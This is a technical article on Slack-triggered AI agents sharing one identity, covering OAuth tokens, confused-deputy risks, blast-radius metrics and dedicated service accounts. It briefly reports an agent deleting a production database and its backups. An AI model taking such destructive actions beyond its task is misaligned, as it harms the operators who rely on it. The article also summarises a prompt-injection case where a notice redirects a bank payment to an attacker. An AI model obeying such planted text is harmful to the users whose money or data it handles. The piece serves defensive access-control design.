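# Slack-triggered AI agents under one shared identity: what their tool calls can reach

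## How a Slack message becomes a tool call, and whose account it uses

An AI agent in Slack is a program that people start by mentioning its name in a channel. It passes their messages to a language model, looks things up or makes changes in other systems based on the model's output, and posts the result in the same thread. Teams use such agents to investigate outages, summarize support tickets and query business data. One commercial example is Claude Tag, a single assistant shared by the whole channel, which Anthropic launched in beta on June 23, 2026.

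A Slack-triggered agent can run under a shared identity, so all its calls to other systems use that identity no matter who asked. A contractor and the head of engineering then have the same access through the agent. That access depends on the accounts behind the identity, which people easily misjudge. A typical setup has a bot name in Slack, an identifier at a tool provider and a login at GitHub, and any of these could be mistaken for "the agent".

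### The parts

A Slack app is the registration that lets a program take part in a Slack workspace. A new app has no access, so the developer requests scopes. Each scope permits certain actions or access to certain data, such as reading the messages in a channel. When someone installs the app, Slack issues it a token, a secret string that the program sends with each request. According to Slack's *Tokens* page, a bot token belongs to the app, not a person, so the app stays installed even after the company deactivates the installer's account. A user token gives the program one workspace member's access, and whatever the program writes with it appears as that member's action. The agent traced below uses a bot token.

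The language model only produces text, so the developer gives it a list of tools, which are functions the surrounding program can run, such as "fetch this pull request". To use a tool, the model outputs its name and arguments. The program then makes the call and returns the result to the model. Passwords and tokens can therefore stay in the program and out of the model's input.

GitHub and similar systems require their own proof of permission. Under OAuth, a widely used standard, a person signs in to GitHub, reads what access an application requests, and consents. GitHub then issues a token to the application, which never receives the person's password. The account used to give consent may be an employee's own or a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person.

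Auth0, an identity company, defines authentication as proving a user's identity before granting access. Authorization is the decision about what that identity may do. A Slack agent can authenticate the person asking and still get authorization wrong by applying somebody else's permissions.

### One request, step by step

Arcade sells a service that stores credentials and runs tool calls for AI agents. In July 2026 it published a tutorial for a small incident-triage agent modelled on Claude Tag. When something breaks in production, an engineer mentions the bot, and the agent checks recent code changes in GitHub, logs in the monitoring service Datadog, and incidents in PagerDuty, which alerts the engineers on call. The code is three short Python files, so readers can inspect each step.

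When someone mentions the agent in Slack, Slack sends a block of data to the developer's server. Slack's *app_mention event* reference shows that this data includes the message text, the channel, a timestamp, and the sender's Slack user ID, such as U061F7AUR. It does not include the sender's email address or any of their credentials. The data also has fields named "token" and "authorizations", but neither indicates what the sender may do in GitHub. According to Slack's *The Events API* guide, "token" is a deprecated way of checking that a request came from Slack, and "authorizations" describes an installation of the app.

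Before acting on the event, the server must check that it came from Slack. Slack computes a keyed fingerprint (an HMAC) over a version number, the timestamp and the raw request body, using a signing secret it shares with the app. The server repeats the computation and compares the results. Slack's sample code also rejects any request whose timestamp is more than five minutes off, to prevent anyone from resending an old request. Slack Bolt, the framework in the tutorial, checks the signature automatically. The signed body includes the user ID, so the server has good grounds to believe that the message came from that Slack account.

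The server must also answer within three seconds, or Slack treats the delivery as failed and retries up to three times. Arcade warns that a program that does not discard the duplicates can run the same tools twice.

The program then compares the channel's ID with an allowlist in its settings and ignores mentions from channels not on the list. It also ignores messages from bots, so that it cannot answer itself in a loop. It does not check which person sent the message, so anyone who can post in an approved channel passes these checks.

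Slack's event holds only the message that triggered it, so the program uses its bot token to fetch up to 50 messages from the thread. It writes each one as the speaker's ID, a colon and the text. Then it calls the agent function with this transcript and the value of the ARCADE_USER_ID setting.

At this step the program loses track of who made the request, because it never reads the event's "user" field. The requester's Slack ID reaches the model only because their message is in the thread, and the transcript puts each author's ID at the start of their message. No label marks which message is the request. Because Slack messages can run over several lines, a participant could type a line that starts with a colleague's ID, and it would look like any other in the transcript. The agent function has a parameter called "user_id", which a reviewer could easily take for the requester's ID, but it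 holds the fixed setting and is the same on every request.

The model receives the transcript, instructions and six tools. Two GitHub tools list repository activity and fetch pull requests, two Datadog tools search and aggregate data, and two PagerDuty tools list incidents and log entries. All six are read-only, and Arcade picked them individually because its full toolkits include write operations. The model can make up to eight rounds of calls before the program stops. With each call, the program sends Arcade the tool's name, the model's arguments and ARCADE_USER_ID.

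The model chooses the tool and the arguments but not the user ID, so nobody can talk it into naming a user with more permissions. It also means that a requester with fewer permissions than the shared identity is never limited to them. When the model has finished, the program uses its bot token to post the answer in the thread.

### The identity and the accounts behind it

Arcade describes ARCADE_USER_ID as the single shared identity under which every tool call runs, and the tutorial sets it to the email address of the developer's Arcade account. The ID is a label under which Arcade stores credentials. According to Arcade's *Authorized Tool Calling* guide, the developer passes in an identifier of their choice, and Arcade reuses the tokens stored for it until they expire or someone revokes them. The tutorial warns that setting the ID doesn't create service accounts in GitHub or PagerDuty, and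 that a developer who wants the agent to have its own accounts there must use those accounts when giving consent.

The developer authorizes access to GitHub and PagerDuty once, before the agent goes live, by running a script that prints authorization links, opening them in a browser and agreeing. GitHub issues its token for whichever account gave consent, which is probably the developer's own if they are following a tutorial. According to Arcade's *Secure and Brand the Auth Flow in Production* page, the standard check during development requires the person who consents to sign in to Arcade as a member of the project. In a small trial, that person is likely to be the developer.

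GitHub attributes a request made with a user-to-server token to the user who authorized the app. Any resulting audit log entry lists that user as the actor and shows that the request came through an app's user-to-server token. The token's access is limited to what both the user and the app are allowed to do, in accounts that have installed the app. Arcade's *GitHub* reference page is confusing about attribution because its comparison table describes this type of app as acting as itself, but Arcade later says on the same page that it uses user-to-server tokens. GitHub's documentation should settle the matter, since GitHub attributes the requests.

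PagerDuty works in much the same way. Under its *Scoped OAuth Apps* rules, a user token reaches only data that the consenting person can reach, within the scopes an administrator has approved. The app's actions appear under that person's name, so if the app acknowledges an incident, the timeline shows that the person did. The tutorial's two PagerDuty tools only read data, but Arcade's *PagerDuty* page lists permission to write incidents among the scopes its server requests. So "read-only" describes the developer's list of tools, and the stored token may allow more.

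Arcade's *Datadog* tools use an API key and an application key instead of a consent screen. The developer enters both as secrets in Arcade's dashboard. According to Datadog's *API and Application Keys* page, the API key belongs to the organization, but the application key belongs to the user who created it and has all of that user's permissions by default. If the company disables the user's account, Datadog revokes the application key. Arcade recommends using a service account or a key with only the permissions the tools need.

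| System | What the tutorial's agent presents | Whose access applies |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Bot token | The app's own, within its scopes |
| GitHub | OAuth token that Arcade keeps under ARCADE_USER_ID | The GitHub user who consented, within the app's permissions |
| PagerDuty | OAuth token that Arcade keeps under ARCADE_USER_ID | The PagerDuty user who consented, within the approved scopes |
| Datadog | API key and application key, which Arcade keeps as secrets | The owner of the application key, within any scopes on it |

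Downstream accounts are the accounts that tool calls use in the connected systems. One shared identity at Arcade can be linked to several downstream accounts, which may belong to different people.

Suppose a developer named Priya set up the agent and authorized it with her own GitHub account. Tom, a contractor in the incident channel who has no GitHub account, asks the bot what changed in the payments repository that morning. The model picks the tool that lists repository activity. Arcade finds Priya's token, and GitHub checks whether Priya has access to the repository. She does, so the list of changes goes back to the model and then into the channel. If GitHub logs the request, it records Priya as the user and not Tom, whose question is recorded in the Slack thread.

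### Why Slack's evidence is no use to GitHub

Forwarding the event's signature to GitHub as proof that Tom made the request would not fix this. GitHub cannot check the signature because it does not have the signing secret. Even if it could, GitHub would only have a Slack user ID that matches nothing in its own records.

Socket Mode, Slack's other delivery method, has the same gap. Events arrive over an authenticated connection instead of as separately signed requests, but Girouard points out in *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* (August 2026) that neither method supplies a credential for the user that works outside Slack. Slack can issue a token that verifies a person's identity, but only after that person logs in, and mentioning a bot doesn't log them in. Girouard calls the identity whose permissions govern a request the "principal." When an agent uses one static token for everybody,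 the missing principal is the requester. Girouard works for Keycard, which sells a product to fill this gap, but the technical point agrees with the event format that Slack documents.

The agent can act with a requester's own permissions only if someone has linked that person's Slack ID to the right account in each connected system. This isn't possible in GitHub for a requester like Tom, who has no account there.

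### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call what happened between Tom, Priya and the agent a confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story concerned a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

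A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describes the problem. The compiler also recorded each user's computer time in a billing file. The system let the compiler write to that file but barred ordinary users from it. A user asked for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

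No one had stolen a password, and the access check worked as designed, but it checked the compiler's permissions when the user had chosen the file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the Slack case, the agent takes the compiler's place, and Priya's token corresponds to the right to write the billing file. Tom's question destroys nothing, but GitHub makes the same kind of check. It checks whether Priya may read the repository and cannot check whether Tom may. The compiler at least had the user's authority as well as its own. The tutorial's agent has none of Tom's permissions, so even more careful code could not fall back on them.

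Whether Tom's question counts as misuse depends on what the company meant to allow. If it had decided that everyone in the incident channel may see changes to the payments code, Tom's membership in the channel would give him authority, whatever his GitHub permissions. Arcade calls one fixed identity the right starting point for a read-only agent. Girouard, whose employer sells the alternative, agrees that an agent serving a whole channel should usually act under its own identity. Under Slack's stricter *Agent design* guidance, an agent should not be able to read or use information that the person invoking it could not reach alone. By that standard, the answer Tom received is a breach, however carefully someone chose the channel's members.

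A company can reasonably choose the looser rule, but in the tutorial's setup it is quite possible that nobody made that choice. In GitHub, the agent can reach whatever the company let Priya reach for her own work, limited only by the app's permissions and the six tools. The people who approved her access were not considering whether Tom should have it too.

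## Working out what one shared identity exposes

Priya's company needs to know how much the agent exposes before it can decide whether to accept that exposure. Security engineers call this the blast radius, meaning everything that could be read or changed through the agent if a person misuses it, the model makes a mistake or the agent's credential leaks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, derives the blast radius from what the agent can do, which depends on its credentials, its tools, its network routes and any other service that can act on its behalf. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave production alone does not shrink the blast radius, because the agent still holds the same credentials.

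Jarmak recounts a case from spring 2026 in which an agent reportedly deleted a production database in nine seconds. The agent's credential also gave it access to the backups, and nobody could recover them. This is one practitioner's account, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. But listing what the credential could reach would have shown that it covered both the database and its backups.

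### Who can start the work

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange the parties to a tool call in five layers, which they call the principal hierarchy. They use "principal" more broadly than Girouard does, for any party whose identity, authority or accountability matters to the call. Priya's agent fits the layers like this:

| Layer | Party | In Priya's setup |
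|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human whose request starts the work | Tom |
| 1 | The operator, who configures the agent and supplies its credentials | The company, through Priya |
| 2 | The main agent, which plans and picks tools | The language model and the program around it |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which do parts of the task | None |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, which carry out the calls | GitHub, Datadog, PagerDuty and Slack |

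Authority should start with the human at Layer 0, and each step down should pass on the same authority or less. Priya's setup violates this at GitHub, where Tom's request arrives with Priya's authority. A proper service identity does not fix the problem by itself. Surapani and colleagues found in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, that every call can be traced to the agent's service role but not to the human behind it.

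GitHub cannot tell the requesters apart, so the inventory has to start with a list of everyone who can make a request. That list often has to include more than the channel's current members, because any full member of a Slack workspace can join a public channel and ask. By default, anyone in a channel that has the Claude Tag app can address it, according to Anthropic's *Restrict access*. Claude may also answer a message that does not mention it, and it follows replies in threads where it is already active.

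An administrator can restrict who uses Claude Tag, but the restriction covers only messages sent directly by people. Claude can still reply to a post from an app, bot or automated workflow that mentions it. If a support form posts each customer's message to the channel and mentions the agent, customers belong on the list of people who can ask it for something. The tutorial's agent ignores bot messages, so customers can't reach it this way.

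Slack guests, such as contractors who can see only a few channels, belong on the list if the settings let them ask. Claude Tag is off by default in any channel that includes a guest, but an administrator can set it to answer guests with the channel's own access. In channels shared with another company, Claude answers only where an administrator has turned it on, and then with limited access, according to Anthropic's *For Slack admins*.

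Anthropic's *Agent identity* lists both mentions and scheduled tasks as ways to start a session, so some work starts without anyone asking for it at the time. The inventory should name everyone who can create or edit each schedule, since they decide what the agent will do later.

It helps to keep a separate list of people whose text the agent reads. When an administrator bars a member from using Claude, Claude can still read that member's posts as context. Pull requests, tickets and log entries may contain text from people outside the Slack workspace. Any of this text could carry a prompt injection, which is text the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

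### Four limits in each connected system

Four things limit what the agent can do in a connected system: the list of tools that the program offers the model, the scope of the token, the permissions of the downstream account, and the network rules on where the program may connect. The agent can reach a resource only if all four allow it.

The tool list is the easiest to read, but also the easiest to overrate. Arcade's tutorial agent has six read-only tools, so its model cannot merge a pull request even if the token would allow it. But a tool's name does not show what the tool can act on. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent that has to raise a standing rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. An attacker uses text in the notice to tell the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool with different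 arguments, so a list of permitted tool names allows both.

For each tool, the inventory should record which arguments the model fills in and what they can refer to. A tool that fetches pull requests from any repository the model names can reach every repository the account can, while fixing one repository in the code limits the tool to that repository. If the agent can run its own code, the tool list limits very little, and restricting the agent's access depends on the other three limits.

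Token scopes can only narrow the access a user already has, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. They can also be too coarse to help. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that an OAuth app cannot request read-only access to source code, so an OAuth app token that lets the agent read private code also lets it change that code wherever the account has write access. GitHub recommends building a GitHub App instead, which has finer permissions.

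The reviewer needs to check what the account's permissions allow indirectly as well as directly. In Jarmak's example, an agent that has no permission to delete a backup might still be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit an access policy, fetch an administrator's stored token, or use an unrestricted helper service to delete the backup.

Network rules matter most for agents that run code. Claude Tag runs each thread in its own isolated sandbox, and a component called Agent Proxy blocks requests from the sandbox to any host that the settings do not allow. Any one of three layers of settings can allow a host, so a reviewer has to combine the hosts allowed by all three. By default, a new environment can reach a documented set of package registries and developer sites. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside the Agent Proxy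 rules.

Slack also belongs in the inventory, because the agent reads it. By default, Claude Tag's workspace search covers all public channels, including ones Claude has not joined. Employees can already open those channels themselves, so search gives them little new access. Guests can't open those channels themselves, and Anthropic turns search off in any channel that includes a guest.

A test shows what the account can reach, which may differ from what its settings pages describe. Jarmak recommends testing that a permitted action succeeds and that the connected system itself refuses a prohibited one. For a GitHub account, that means using the agent's own credential to try to read a repository the agent needs for its job, then one it doesn't. Asking the agent in Slack to read the forbidden repository is less reliable, because the model may not attempt a read that the account would allow.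 The test needs repeating whenever a role, scope or tool endpoint changes.

### How far access usually exceeds the job

An inventory like this will probably turn up more access than the job needs. Sharma and colleagues note that researchers have measured the gap between granted and used rights for decades, in Android apps, cloud roles and elsewhere. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. Their software finds each call to a cloud service in the source code, looks up the permissions it needs, and compares them with those the developers granted. The developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, and the code needed 1,896. Much of that gap comes from wildcards, which grant whole groups of permissions at once. The median application had nine permissions and needed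 one.

Applications whose functions all share one policy are a close parallel to a shared identity. In the same study, the 699 applications of this kind had 739 permissions on average, while the 52 that used only separate policies for each function averaged 23. In one task-management application, five functions use the same database table and share six permissions, although each function needs only one. The application therefore grants 30 permissions but needs only five. An agent's shared account likewise must have the access that the most demanding request needs, and every other request gets that access too.

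Sharing may not have caused the whole difference between the averages, since applications with separate policies may differ in other ways. The software also misses calls made through some third-party libraries, so it undercounts what some applications need.

A team cannot simply run this kind of analysis on its Slack agent, because the agent's code shows which tools exist, but the model decides during each task which repository to read. Someone first has to write down what access the job needs, then compare that with the access the account has.

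### Reads, writes and credentials that work unattended

The inventory should list reads and writes separately, because an agent often needs broad access for one and little or none for the other. Jarmak cites one organization's account of running agents internally for a year, in which agents reasoned from incomplete information when their permissions were too narrow, and small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were broad. Jarmak would let an agent that investigates a failed release read the deployment settings, logs and health checks, but not start a rollback. If the agent proposes one, it names the service and the version, and a person or a separate policy approves only that operation.

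Read-only access still allows disclosure, since anything the agent can read may end up in its output. This matters more for a Slack agent than for most software, because it is built to post what it reads.

A token set up in advance also keeps working between requests, which Surapani and colleagues call a standing privilege. A scheduled task can use it, and so can a faulty program that keeps retrying or anyone who has copied the token. The tool list and the agent's network rules restrict only the agent's own program. Someone who uses the token from another computer is limited only by the token's scope, the account's permissions, and any restrictions the connected system places on where requests come from.

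The inventory therefore needs to record, for each system, both what the agent can do and what anyone holding its credential can do. For the tutorial's PagerDuty connection, the credential holder can probably do more, since the stored token may allow writes.

### Two measures

Reach per call and excess access are two numbers for comparing setups. Reach per call is the number of resources that the account in use can access, so it includes every repository that a call could have read, even if the call read only one. Excess access is calculated by counting, for each person allowed to ask the agent, the resources that the agent can reach but that person cannot, and then adding up the counts.

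In symbols, let A be the set of resources that the agent's account can reach, P the set of people who may ask, and U(p) the set of resources that person p can reach without the agent. Then:

Reach per call = |A|

Excess access = Σ |A \ U(p)|, summed over every p in P

The bars mean "the number of items in", and A \ U(p) means the items in A that are not in U(p). If the agent uses each requester's own permissions, A depends on the requester.

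Reach indicates how much a single bad call could affect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in language-model agents, describes precedents for this measure. These methods define the scope of an action's impact as every resource the subject can access in a graph of permissions. Excess access also depends on the requesters, so a repository counts once for each person who gains access to it through the agent. Excess access indicates how far the agent undoes the permissions the company has set for its staff.

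Each connected system needs its own count, because a total that combines repositories with database tables is meaningless. If the agent's access differs between channels, each channel needs a separate count too. A person who belongs to several channels can use the access of any of them by choosing where to ask.

### A channel with 40 members

Suppose a channel has 40 members. 25 are engineers who can all read the same 30 repositories, and the other 15 can read none. The agent needs six of those 30 for its job. The person who built the agent is not in the channel and can read 120 repositories, including those 30.

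If the agent uses the builder's personal account, it can reach 120 repositories. Each of the 25 engineers gains access to 120 − 30 = 90 repositories, and each of the 15 others gains access to all 120. Excess access is 25 × 90 + 15 × 120 = 2,250 + 1,800 = 4,050.

Suppose the company gives the agent a dedicated account (a service account made for this one agent in this one system) and lets it read only the six repositories. Reach falls to 6. The engineers gain nothing, since they can already read all six, but the 15 other people gain access to six each, so excess access is 15 × 6 = 90. If only engineers may send the agent requests, excess access is 0.

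Under per-user delegation, each call runs with the requester's permissions in the connected system. Nobody can get anything through the agent that they could not already get themselves, so excess access is 0. But the agent can still reach all 30 of an engineer's repositories when that engineer makes a request.

| Arrangement | Reach per call | Excess access |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's personal account | 120 | 4,050 |
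| Dedicated account for the 6 repositories | 6 | 90 |
| Same dedicated account, only engineers may ask | 6 | 0 |
| Per-user delegation | 30 for an engineer, 0 for the others | 0 |

Per-user delegation removes excess access, but a narrow dedicated account can have a smaller reach. If an engineer asks a harmless question and the model misreads it, or follows an instruction hidden in a ticket, the resulting call could touch 24 repositories unrelated to the job under per-user delegation, but none of them under the dedicated account. Excess access is the relevant measure for someone mainly worried about colleagues seeing things they should not, and reach for someone mainly worried about the agent going wrong.

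A team can also combine the two approaches, because GitHub also limits a user-to-server token to what the app itself can access. If the app can access only the six repositories, an engineer's request can reach all six, anyone else's can reach none, and excess access stays at 0. The drawback is that every requester needs a linked GitHub account.

More than half of the 4,050 comes from the engineers. If the company kept the builder's account and let only engineers ask, excess access would still be 2,250. Restricting who may ask works well in the third row of the table because the account is already narrow.

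The numbers can also change within weeks of launch, even if nobody changes the agent. If the builder's manager gives the builder access to ten more repositories that no one in the channel can read, reach rises to 130 and excess access rises by 40 × 10 = 400. If ten people from marketing who have no GitHub access join the channel, excess access rises by 10 × 120 = 1,200 with the original personal account, and by 60 with the dedicated one.

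### When the agent is a confused deputy

Hardy's story of the compiler and the billing file shows what a confused deputy is. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the idea into a condition that a reviewer can check. They draw a graph that includes users, tools, databases and the agent itself. The set R holds the permissions: the pair (a, b) is in R if a may access b. Suppose an authenticated user starts a task, and the agent accesses some target while carrying it out. The agent is a confused deputy if

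(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In words, the agent is allowed to access the target but the user is not. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work, so it answers.

Suppose a designer in the 40-person channel who has no GitHub access asks about a repository, and the agent looks it up with the builder's account. Both parts of the condition hold. If an engineer asks about one of their own 30 repositories, the first part fails and there is no confused deputy. If the same engineer asks about one of the other 90, both parts hold, even though the engineer is a legitimate GitHub user. Excess access is the number of person-repository pairs for which both parts hold. With the builder's account there are 4,050 such pairs, and any one of them becomes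 a breach of R when that person asks about that repository and the agent looks it up.

The result depends on what the company puts in R. If R includes only GitHub permissions, the dedicated account leaves 90 pairs. If the company decides that everyone in the channel may learn what is in the six repositories, it adds those 90 pairs to R, and the agent stops being a confused deputy without any change in GitHub. A manager can make that decision sensibly by looking at six repositories and 15 names. Approving 4,050 pairs with the same care would be much harder, and the list would change whenever the builder's access did.

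Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of source authorization, one of their four security properties. But their formal definition of that property requires only that instructions come from an authenticated source, and the designer is one. The pair of conditions is the better test because it depends on what the sender may access.

The condition is hard to apply to scheduled tasks because no user is making a request when they run. The reviewer can at least treat whoever set up the schedule as the user and compare the agent's access with that person's.

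### Sensitivity, combined data and readers

Both measures count a public style guide and a repository full of customer records as one resource each. The obvious repair is to give each resource a weight. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) defines the impact of a compromised identity as the sum of the weights of all the services reachable from it:

BR = Σ w(v), summed over every reachable service v

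The paper then multiplies each identity's total by the probability that someone compromises it, so the identities most likely to be compromised should control the least weight. An agent that reads text from customers and outside contributors is probably more exposed than a nightly backup job, which is a reason to give the agent less weight to control.

Writes need their own weights. Sharma and colleagues weight unnecessary tool calls by whether their effects are reversible and how far they extend. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user weighs 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else weighs 3. An irreversible action weighs 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it affects someone else or moves money. On that scale, waking an on-call engineer by mistake would count as much as 27 unnecessary reads. A team could reasonably choose other weights. The scale also doesn't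 account for how sensitive the data is, so a team would have to add that separately.

The exposure from combining data is harder to estimate. An agent that reads support tickets, Slack messages and code changes might work out which customer a security flaw affected, even if none of the three systems contains that fact. Surapani and colleagues call this aggregation inference. They rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. Limiting what an agent learns by combining sources was the only requirement on which no family rated above "partial".

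*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that could help somewhat. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, and each action uses up part of a fixed allowance. The agent can then reach only resources whose weight is no greater than the remaining allowance. This limits how much an agent can take in during a task. It does not detect when two facts that are harmless separately become sensitive together, unless someone foresaw the combination and set the weights accordingly.

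Excess access also measures the agent's access only against that of the person who asks, not that of everyone else in the channel. Suppose only engineers may use the dedicated account, and one of them asks about a payments repository. Excess access is 0, but the 15 members who cannot open that repository can read the answer in the thread. The same exposure occurs with per-user delegation, where the answer could draw on any of the engineer's 30 repositories.

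## Giving the agent its own accounts in the connected systems

In the 40-person channel, a dedicated GitHub account cut the agent's reach from 120 repositories to six. To limit its reach in every connected system, someone has to create a new account in each one and give consent as that account.

### What goes wrong with a person's account

A person's account usually contains things that nobody meant to share with a channel. Claude Tag's Google connectors can read Drive, Calendar and Gmail, and Anthropic warns that anyone in a channel where the connectors are on can ask Claude to read whatever the signed-in account can access. If an administrator signs in with their own account, colleagues in those channels can ask Claude to read the administrator's email messages.

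Because GitHub logs Tom's questions under Priya's name, she may have to answer for activity she knew nothing about. If someone steals her password, the thief's activity is also harder to spot among the agent's entries.

The agent's access to Datadog's logs also depends on Priya staying at the company, because the company will disable her account when she leaves. It could keep the account open for the agent, but then a former employee's login would still have all her access.

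### How common shared credentials are

Surveys suggest that many organizations let agents share credentials, but companies that sell identity products paid for all of these surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit industry group, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. For their agents, 44% "use or plan to use" static API keys, which work until someone changes them, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. Strata, an identity company, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Strata's own article presents both percentages as current use and adds that 35% rely on shared service accounts.

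The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports on a second survey, which received 228 responses in January 2026. It found that 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human user identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to software. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some organizations use more than one of these approaches. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

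In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 21% of 306 security executives said in June 2026 that their organizations use shared credentials or broad-permission service accounts to govern agents' access. Okta surveyed more senior people, a third of them in the UK, and counted service accounts only if their permissions were broad. The lower figure, 21% compared with 43%, therefore does not show that practice improved in five months.

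In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), Okta also asked 492 knowledge workers what they had entered, uploaded or shared with an AI tool or agent in the past six months, and 16% chose login credentials and passwords. That figure covers workers who shared secrets themselves, not administrators who connected an agent with a shared key.

None of these surveys reports on Slack agents separately. The 31% who let agents use human identities come closest to Priya's setup, and that practice is common enough that a reviewer should check for it early.

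### Creating the account and giving consent

The right kind of account depends on what the connected system offers. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* recommends these patterns, which would suit other agents as well:

| Connected system | Account to create |
|---|---|
| Google Drive, Calendar, Docs | A separate Google user, with only the necessary folders and calendars shared |
| Datadog, Snowflake, Sentry | A service account with a read-only role or access to one project |
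| Linear, Asana | A separate user seat, with an access token made from that seat |
| AWS, Google Cloud | A separate cloud identity with the narrowest policy that covers the work |

In Google Workspace, an administrator can also take the riskier route of giving a service account domain-wide delegation, which lets it act as any user in the company's domain. Anthropic advises restricting the delegation to the agent's own Google user and the fewest possible scopes. Without that restriction, an account created to protect one administrator's mailbox could access every mailbox in the domain.

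Priya needs a second GitHub user for the tutorial's agent because Arcade's GitHub connection uses tokens that act on behalf of a user. She gives the new user read access to the six repositories.

The agent's account should be narrowed first, because a Claude Tag connector has no setting for which pages, folders or projects Claude may read. An administrator can limit a credential to certain web addresses, paths and request types, such as allowing reads but not deletions. According to Anthropic, those limits control which API endpoints Claude can call, not which records come back. If the agent may call a wiki's "get page" endpoint, it can fetch every page its account can open, so the wiki's own permissions have to exclude any pages it shouldn't read.

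Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant is not fully consistent. Its setup instructions recommend read-only access for documents, data warehouses, monitoring and sales tools, and write access for code and issue trackers. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) reports that the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and reduce it later, but it also advises starting with a few channels and adding access one grant at a time. Starting small is safer with sensitive data, because removing a folder from the account does not remove what people have already read in Slack.

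When Priya gives consent, she has to sign in to GitHub as the agent, though she can still sign in to Arcade as herself. A browser already signed in to her own GitHub account will normally offer to continue as Priya. Using a separate browser profile avoids this.

If the agent is already running, Arcade can keep using Priya's old token even after the new GitHub user is created. She has to revoke that token before rerunning the authorization script.

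When an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the main connectors tab in Claude Tag, it is on in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. To avoid this, they can put the credential in a new access bundle. A bundle is a named set of credentials, repositories and instructions, and a new one applies nowhere until someone attaches it to a channel or a wider scope. If someone else administers the service, that person can enter some types of secret directly through a setup link, so nobody has to paste them into a chat. The credential then waits for approval.

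**The agent's account should have a name that people will recognize.** Anthropic's example is an address such as claude@yourcompany.example.com. A security analyst who sees that name in a log knows it belongs to the agent. If the company runs two agents, each needs its own account so that the analyst can tell which one acted.

The administrator can test the agent's account by starting a new Slack thread, asking the agent to read one named document that the account should be able to open, and then checking the log. Jarmak's second test, a read that the connected system should refuse, is just as important. Claude Tag's "Test connection" button is less conclusive because it can check a service's default address instead of the one the administrator entered, so a working key for a regional server may fail this check.

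The last check is the connected system's own audit log, where the document request should appear under the agent's name. If it appears under Priya's, the agent is still using her account, whatever the settings page shows.

### How Claude Tag keeps the key away from the model

A dedicated account still needs a credential, and someone has to store it. Claude Tag keeps it outside the place where the model's code runs. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to chart last week's errors from Datadog. Anthropic describes the path in roughly these steps:

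1. The mention starts a session in the thread's sandbox, which does not contain the credentials that administrators have set up.
2. Claude runs code in the sandbox that sends a request to Datadog's address, without a key.
3. The request reaches Agent Proxy, which compares it with the rules for the channel, then the workspace, then the organization.
4. If a credential's rule matches, the proxy retrieves that credential from a separate credential store and adds it to the request. Security engineers call this credential injection. If the rules allow the address but no credential matches, the request goes out without one. If nothing allows it, the proxy blocks it.
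5. Datadog answers the request as it would for any service account. The data returns to the sandbox, and Claude posts the chart in the thread.

The settings page never displays a credential after it is saved, and Agent Proxy sends the credential only to the addresses listed for it. The proxy carries only web traffic, so Claude has to query a warehouse through its web API rather than the database's native protocol. The proxy also blocks cloud metadata endpoints, the internal addresses where a program on a cloud server can often get that server's credentials.

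The separate proxy for GitHub traffic limits requests to the repositories an administrator has granted to the channel, but Anthropic notes that Claude may still be able to clone public repositories outside that list.

Because the model never receives the Datadog key, it cannot print the key in Slack, even in response to a prompt injection. A malicious package that Claude installs in the sandbox cannot find the key in a file or an environment variable. The key also stays out of the session transcript. This protection covers only the credentials in the store. If an engineer pastes a password into the thread or leaves one in a repository, Claude may still read it.

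Hiding the key doesn't prevent misuse of the access. If the agent's Datadog account can delete a dashboard, Claude can delete it without seeing the key. Agent Proxy adds the key to every request that matches the rule, including one that Claude makes because of a misleading ticket or one that a malicious package sends from the sandbox. It checks where the request is going but can't determine whether Tom should see the result. Similarly, the user of Hardy's compiler could make it use its permission to write the billing file without obtaining that permission.

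### Replacing the stored key with a short-lived token

A company can avoid storing a key for some systems. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a beta feature in which Anthropic signs a token identifying the company, the agent and the destination, valid for 10 minutes. AWS or Google Cloud checks the token and returns a temporary credential, which Agent Proxy uses for the request. A company can also run its own gateway or authorization server to accept the token.

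The receiving system must check which company the token identifies, because every Claude Tag customer's tokens come from the same issuer. All AWS tokens also share the same destination value, so an AWS role that checked only the signature, issuer, destination and expiry could accept a token from another company's Claude. The console can test whether a gateway rejects such a token, but an administrator has to test the other connection types by hand.

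The token identifies the agent, not the requester. It removes a long-lived secret that somebody could steal, but the cloud role still determines how much the agent can reach.

### Whether Claude Tag uses the administrator's own login

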